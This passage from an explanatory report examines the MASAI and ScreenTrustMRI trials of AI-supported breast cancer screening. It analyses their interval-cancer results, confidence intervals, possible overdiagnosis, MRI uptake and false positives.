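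Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support (confidence interval 9% to 51%). They also recalled slightly more women, but a recall was 19% more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. In AITIC, the share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis did not change.

As in AITIC, the comparison measures only a combined effect, in this case of fewer readers and AI markings.

### Interval cancers as an outcome measure

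Detection rates can rise without benefiting patients, because the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed or may have been just as treatable after the next screening round. The rate of interval cancers is a closer measure of patient benefit. These cancers are usually found because they cause symptoms, so few of them are overdiagnosed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, need invasive treatment more often and have a higher death rate. A screening method that lowers their number has probably found some dangerous cancers sooner.

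Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists classified each mammogram as a true negative, as showing minimal signs of cancer, or as a false negative. No reader could be expected to find cancer in the true negatives. ecancer cites estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted at the previous screen.

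A better AI model does not necessarily prevent more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.

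Even a proven fall in interval cancers would not show how many deaths a programme had prevented, because some women whose cancers were found earlier would have survived with a later diagnosis, and others would still die of the disease.

### The 12% difference in interval cancers

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group 93, which gives a ratio of 0.88. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

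MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so AI support would pass if the trial could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, or about 19 extra cancers in a group of this size. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside the margin. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been about 21% and the trial would have failed.

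Demonstrating a reduction would have required a much larger difference. With 93 interval cancers in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 68 or fewer, a difference of at least 25. If 20% to 30% of interval cancers are visible at the previous screen, readers in the control group missed 19 to 28 that they could have seen, and AI-supported readers would have had to catch nearly all such cancers in their own group. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

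*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the 12% difference as non-significant. MASAI's result is still useful to a screening programme short of radiologists. With AI support, the programme could have one reader instead of two for most mammograms and be fairly confident that interval cancers would not rise by a fifth.

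### Higher sensitivity and 65 extra cancers

Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (a sensitivity of 80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the control group (73.8%), with interval cancers counted as missed. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer at the start. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers, for a total of 65 more. Chance may explain part of this difference. The remaining extra cancers either have counterparts in the control group that are still undetected or would never have caused symptoms.

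Extra detections raise this kind of sensitivity even if they prevent no interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections.

The next screening round should help explain the 65 cancers. If radiologists then find more cancers in the control group than in the AI group, AI support found many of the 65 early. If the AI group still has more cancers in total after several rounds, overdiagnosis is the likelier explanation. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team plans to study the next round and, in the longer term, the number of advanced cancers.

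The types of cancer provide some evidence in the meantime. AuntMinnie reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, was 90.7% with AI support and 91.8% without it. These percentages and the interval cancer counts imply the following numbers.

| Cancers found at screening | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 | 45 | 51% |
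| Invasive | 270 | 217 | 24% |

In-situ cancers are more likely to be harmless, so the larger increase in that row is a reason to suspect some overdiagnosis. The European panel argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. That is plausible for many of them, but an invasive cancer that grows too slowly to ever cause symptoms would also be small and confined to the breast when radiologists found it. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

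### Invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. The ratios below account for the slightly different group sizes, and the confidence intervals for the last three rows are calculated from the counts.

| Interval cancers | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
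| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |
| Larger than 2 cm or more advanced (T2+) | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52–1.21) |
| Aggressive subtypes (non-luminal A) | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49–1.08) |

"Aggressive" covers every invasive subtype except luminal A, which usually grows slowly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists luminal B and triple-negative cancers among them.

All the intervals include 1, so chance could explain each difference. The rows also overlap (a large triple-negative tumour counts in all four), so the favourable results are not independent of one another. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, but in ecancer's report Lång says that earlier detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers", which these counts cannot show. The counts are a good reason to examine the same subtypes in EDITH, which will have about four times as many women in each arm.

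### Outside criticism and the researchers' response

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, assessed MASAI in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He values the trial's size, randomised design and use of interval cancers as an outcome. He calls the 12% difference a clinically relevant improvement, but doesn't mention that it could be due to chance.

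He has reservations about how far the results apply elsewhere. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and it did not record race or ethnicity. Its radiologists had moderate to high experience, which is especially important because most mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist. A less experienced radiologist might miss more cancers when reading alone, or rely more on the AI's markings.

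The researchers acknowledge the same limitations. Lång recommends that hospitals use tested AI tools and keep monitoring the results, and says that studies of later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness will clarify the long-term benefits and risks. Even so, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, Lång says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### MRI after a normal mammogram in ScreenTrustMRI

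In ScreenTrustMRI, a high AI score led to a different examination instead of another reading of the same images. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes the final results, published in *The Lancet* in November 2026. The AISmartDensity software analysed mammograms that radiologists had judged normal, from 59,810 women at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. It rated 4,555 of the women (7.6%) as at high risk of a hidden cancer. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which one group was offered an MRI scan and the other continued with ordinary screening.

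*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives interim results and describes the software, which averages three scores: the woman's risk of developing breast cancer, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and any signs of cancer in the image.

The main outcome was delayed detection within 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports rates of 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without. Most of the difference came from interval cancers, with 19.4 fewer per 1,000 women in the MRI group.

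This difference is too large to attribute to chance, unlike the 12% difference in MASAI. But the rates correspond to only about three women in the MRI group and 17 in the other, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 95%.

The rate of 4.8 per 1,000 apparently leaves out cancers found by the extra MRI scan. According to the interim results, the scans found 36 cancers. About a quarter of those that surgeons removed measured 17 mm or more, and three had spread to the lymph nodes. If the large ones counted as delayed, the MRI group's rate would be roughly 18 per 1,000. Leaving them out can be justified, since without the scan these women would have been diagnosed even later. But the fivefold difference then mainly shows that few cancers surfaced after the scan, not that the scan found every cancer while it was small.

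### The AI's part in the result

Both groups in ScreenTrustMRI had high AI scores, so the trial measures the effect of offering MRI to women with high scores. It does not measure how much better the AI selects women than another method would, because that comparison would need a group selected differently, such as by breast density or at random.

Some evidence suggests that the AI's selection of women for MRI works. Among women the AI rated as low-risk, who had only ordinary screening, the rate of delayed detection was just under 3 per 1,000. The rate was about nine times as high among the high-risk women who did not have MRI, although those women had volunteered for the trial and may differ from the others in their risk.

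Salim and colleagues also compare their results with DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in ScreenTrustMRI and 16.5 in DENSE. They acknowledge that these are separate studies. The two trials enrolled different women in different screening programmes, so the AI may not be responsible for the whole difference.

### What happens after the AI's flag

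A high score helps a woman only if she has the scan and the scan finds her cancer. Only 34% of the women invited by the time of the interim report agreed to take part, and 16% of those assigned to MRI did not have it. More women might accept the scan if it were offered as routine care rather than in a trial.

The final results allow a rough estimate of how much acceptance matters. Without MRI, the 4,555 high-risk women would have about 119 delayed cancers, and the low-risk women about 165. If the effect were the same as in the trial, offering MRI to every high-risk woman would prevent about 97 delayed cancers, or a third of the total for both groups. If only 34% accepted the offer on the same terms as the trial's participants, it would prevent about 12% of the total.

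The scans also burdened some women without cancer with further tests and biopsies. Of the 559 women scanned, radiologists recalled 95 for further tests and 71 had a biopsy, 35 of whom did not have cancer. The scans found 36 cancers, but cases of delayed detection fell by only about 14. Some of the other cancers might have been found while still small at the next mammogram, and some may be overdiagnosed. Gudmundsson reports that the effect on deaths and the cost-effectiveness are still unknown.

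AISmartDensity is still a research tool and is not approved for clinical use. Several of the researchers developed it themselves, and two of them co-founded a company that makes AI for breast imaging, according to *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* (Хусаинов, 2026). A trial at other hospitals, run by people with no stake in the software, would be a valuable check.

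A cheaper response to a high score would be for radiologists to reread the mammogram. Salim and colleagues say that some of the mammograms showed subtle suspicious signs in hindsight, and they plan a study in which radiologists reread them. But if a tumour is invisible on the mammogram, another radiologist will not find it by reading the same image, even if the AI was right to flag the patient.
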